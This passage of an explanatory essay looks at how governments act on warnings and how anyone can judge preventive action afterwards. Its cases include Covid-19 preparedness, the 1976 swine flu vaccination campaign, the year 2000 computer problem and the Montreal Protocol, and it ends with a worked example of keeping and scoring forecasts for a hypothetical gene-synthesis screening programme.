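These warnings were good evidence that governments weren't ready for a pandemic, but not that one was coming in 2020, since the same reports could have appeared in a year without one. Officials mostly believed them, but preparation competed with more urgent work. Britain moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. The United States had handed out most of its stockpile of high-grade masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't replaced them. Britain's official Covid inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza and assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did.

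The signs that the COVID-19 pandemic was under way came in January 2020. By the end of the month, Chinese officials had confirmed that the virus spread between people and had closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The World Health Organization had also declared an international emergency. An independent panel later called February a lost month because many governments chose to wait and see.

Taiwan had begun checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By the end of 2020 it had recorded seven Covid-19 deaths in a population of about 23 million, while Britain had recorded more than 70,000 in about 67 million. Early action doesn't account for the whole gap, because Taiwan had other advantages, including strict borders and experience of the 2003 SARS outbreak. But Taiwan's response shows that a government could take the January signs seriously without knowing how bad the disease would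 be.

The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, argues that surprises like this are common because warnings tend to be public long before institutions absorb them. One of its examples is R1, an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 shocked American policymakers in January 2025, even though papers and patents had pointed toward it for months. Wohlstetter's argument is a reason for caution here, because many other companies were also publishing papers and filing patents, and an analyst in 2024 would have needed some way to tell which of them mattered.

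### When the response does the harm

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and every new strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Swine flu did not return that winter. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

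Investigators could tell that the vaccinations had done harm by comparing people who had received them with people who hadn't. Hansen and Tickner report that the syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, but fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December, 107 cases had been reported, including six deaths.

A bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have led to 1,000 to 2,000 cases at those rates, and perhaps 60 to 110 deaths. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have prevented half that many deaths, vaccinating everyone would have been expected to prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 0.3%. Hansen and Tickner also think it isn't obvious, even in hindsight, that the decision was wrong.

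It is easier to criticize officials for barely considering a more reversible option. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of this. The head of the disease control agency and a few colleagues reportedly rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. That was a serious objection, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. But officials could have rehearsed distribution during the summer. Meanwhile, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers and seen only mild symptoms, but Ford's plan included no point at which officials would reconsider the decision in light of such news.

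### When the danger doesn't arrive

If a planner acts and the unwanted future never comes, the warning may have been wrong or the response may have worked. A forecast that leads people to prevent what it predicts looks like a mistake afterward. Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that everybody hears about her profession's failures, but its successes may go unnoticed even inside the government.

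The outcome alone is very weak evidence of whether acting on a warning worked. In the gene-synthesis example, the chance of avoiding the unwanted future is 86% if the screening programme works and 80% if it is useless. Someone who starts out 50% sure that it works and then sees no disaster should become about 52% sure. A researcher would need roughly 600 comparable worlds with the programme and 600 without it to detect the difference reliably from outcomes alone. The planner needs other evidence, either from places that didn't act or from a model of what would have happened without the programme.

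#### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and fixing such programs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent much less than the United States, Britain or Australia, but they also had few serious failures. Many small firms and American schools had also done little. The economist John Quiggin argued from comparisons like these that much of the money was wasted and organisations could have left most of the less important systems alone, then fixed any that failed.

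The comparison is strong evidence against the prediction that unprepared countries would collapse. It is weaker evidence about the value of the repairs, because countries that spent little still benefited from other people's work. A bank in Milan could install software that an American company had already corrected. Countries that started late could also learn which kinds of equipment rarely failed, and some of them depended less on old computers.

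It also compares large efforts with small ones, because hardly any country did nothing. Suppose the first unit of spending repairs banks and power stations and prevents 50 units of harm, while the next nine units prevent only 3. A country that spent ten units would then prevent only 3 more units of harm than a country that spent one. An observer who saw only that difference might call all ten units a waste, when only the last nine were.

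The fault was real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The evidence suggests that repairing critical systems was worthwhile, that the most alarming warnings were wrong, and that a good part of the later spending achieved little, though nobody can say precisely how much.

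#### The ozone layer

Researchers estimate the effect of the Montreal Protocol by simulating a world without it. They first check that a model of the atmosphere reproduces measured ozone levels, then run the same model with the emissions they would expect without the treaty. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues did this in 2009, assuming that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. A later study by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would already have been 40% larger by 2013.

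Measurements support each step between the treaty and the ozone layer. Countries reported making less of the chemicals, and air samples showed that total chlorine and bromine from these chemicals in the lower atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and then fell. Satellite data show that chlorine over Antarctica fell by about 0.8% a year between 2005 and 2016, and the amount of ozone destroyed each winter fell by about 20% over the same period. The ozone hole still varies a lot with the weather and volcanic eruptions, and it was large in several recent years, so one good or bad season is weak evidence of a trend.

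This is much better evidence than there is for the year 2000 repairs, because the chemistry is well understood and scientists could measure every link. The weakest part is the assumption about what people would have done without the treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and once the ozone hole appeared, other governments might have acted anyway. The models are convincing about how lower emissions affected the ozone layer, but they can't tell us how much of the reduction in emissions was due to the treaty. Chipperfield's estimate depends less on this assumption than Newman's, since it covers only 26 years after the treaty, while Newman's covers 78.

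### Keeping a record that others can check

Both evaluations would have been easier if people had written down beforehand what they expected. A planner can do this with little effort. Using invented figures where the earlier examples had none, the record for the gene-synthesis programme might look like this.

| What to record | Entry | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | By 2040, thousands of laboratories can make any DNA sequence unchecked | Apply a definition fixed in advance |
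| Probability | 20% without the programme, 14% with it | Only indirectly, through the other entries |
| Sign | A major manufacturer launches a machine without screening within two years: 24% without the programme, 12% with it | Score the forecast |
| Action | Spend 4 units on building screening into new machines | Compare the plan with the money spent and the dates met |
| Expected effect | In two years, 70% of new machines have screening, instead of 40% | Count the machines and compare with somewhere similar |

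The record should also include warnings the planner considered and rejected, with the reasons. Otherwise nobody can count the misses, and the planner will look better than they are. When something goes wrong, the same entries help show which of the four failures happened. People probably didn't believe the sign if the estimate never moved after it appeared. If the estimate passed the action threshold and the money stayed unspent, they believed the sign but didn't act on it.

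#### Scoring the signs

The planner can give each forecast of a sign a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the sign appeared and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 12% forecast of a launch scores 0.014 if there is no launch and 0.774 if there is one. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A single score is mostly luck, so the average over 30 or 40 signs is far more useful.

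The programme itself makes a launch less likely, so the record should include one forecast with the programme and one without it. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. If the government adopts the programme, the 24% forecast without it can't be checked. A good score on the other forecast shows that the planner understands the world with the programme, which is some reason to trust the 24%, but not proof.

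#### Checking the lever

Next, the planner checks whether the programme had its intended effect. Suppose 30% of new machines had screening before the programme, and 65% have it two years later. Some of that 35-point rise might have happened anyway, so the planner compares it with the rise in a similar country without a programme, where the share went from 28% to 42%, or 14 points. The programme's effect was then about 21 points, compared with the 30 the planner had expected.

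If the reduction in risk is proportional to the spread of screening, the programme cut the risk by 4.2 percentage points instead of six. The expected harm it prevented was still slightly greater than its cost of 4 units. But the neighbouring country has the same weakness as Italy in 2000. If manufacturers sell the same models in both places, the programme also raised the neighbour's share, so the 21-point estimate is too low.

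The planner should choose the comparison country before seeing any results, since a flattering one is easy to find afterward. The inspector's test purchases suggested earlier would show whether the screening in the counted machines works.

#### Estimating what would have happened

The last step is to estimate how likely the unwanted future would have been without the action. Someone other than the planner should do this, preferably using both a comparison group and a model, and should give a range. For gene synthesis, an outside team might put the original risk at between 10% and 25%. If the programme removed about a fifth of that risk, as the 4.2 points out of 20 suggest, it reduced the risk by between 2 and 5 percentage points. The programme was worth its cost at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

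The planner can use this estimate to decide whether to continue the programme, whether or not there has been an outbreak. If there hasn't been one, the planner can claim only to have made an outbreak a few percentage points less likely, not to have prevented it.
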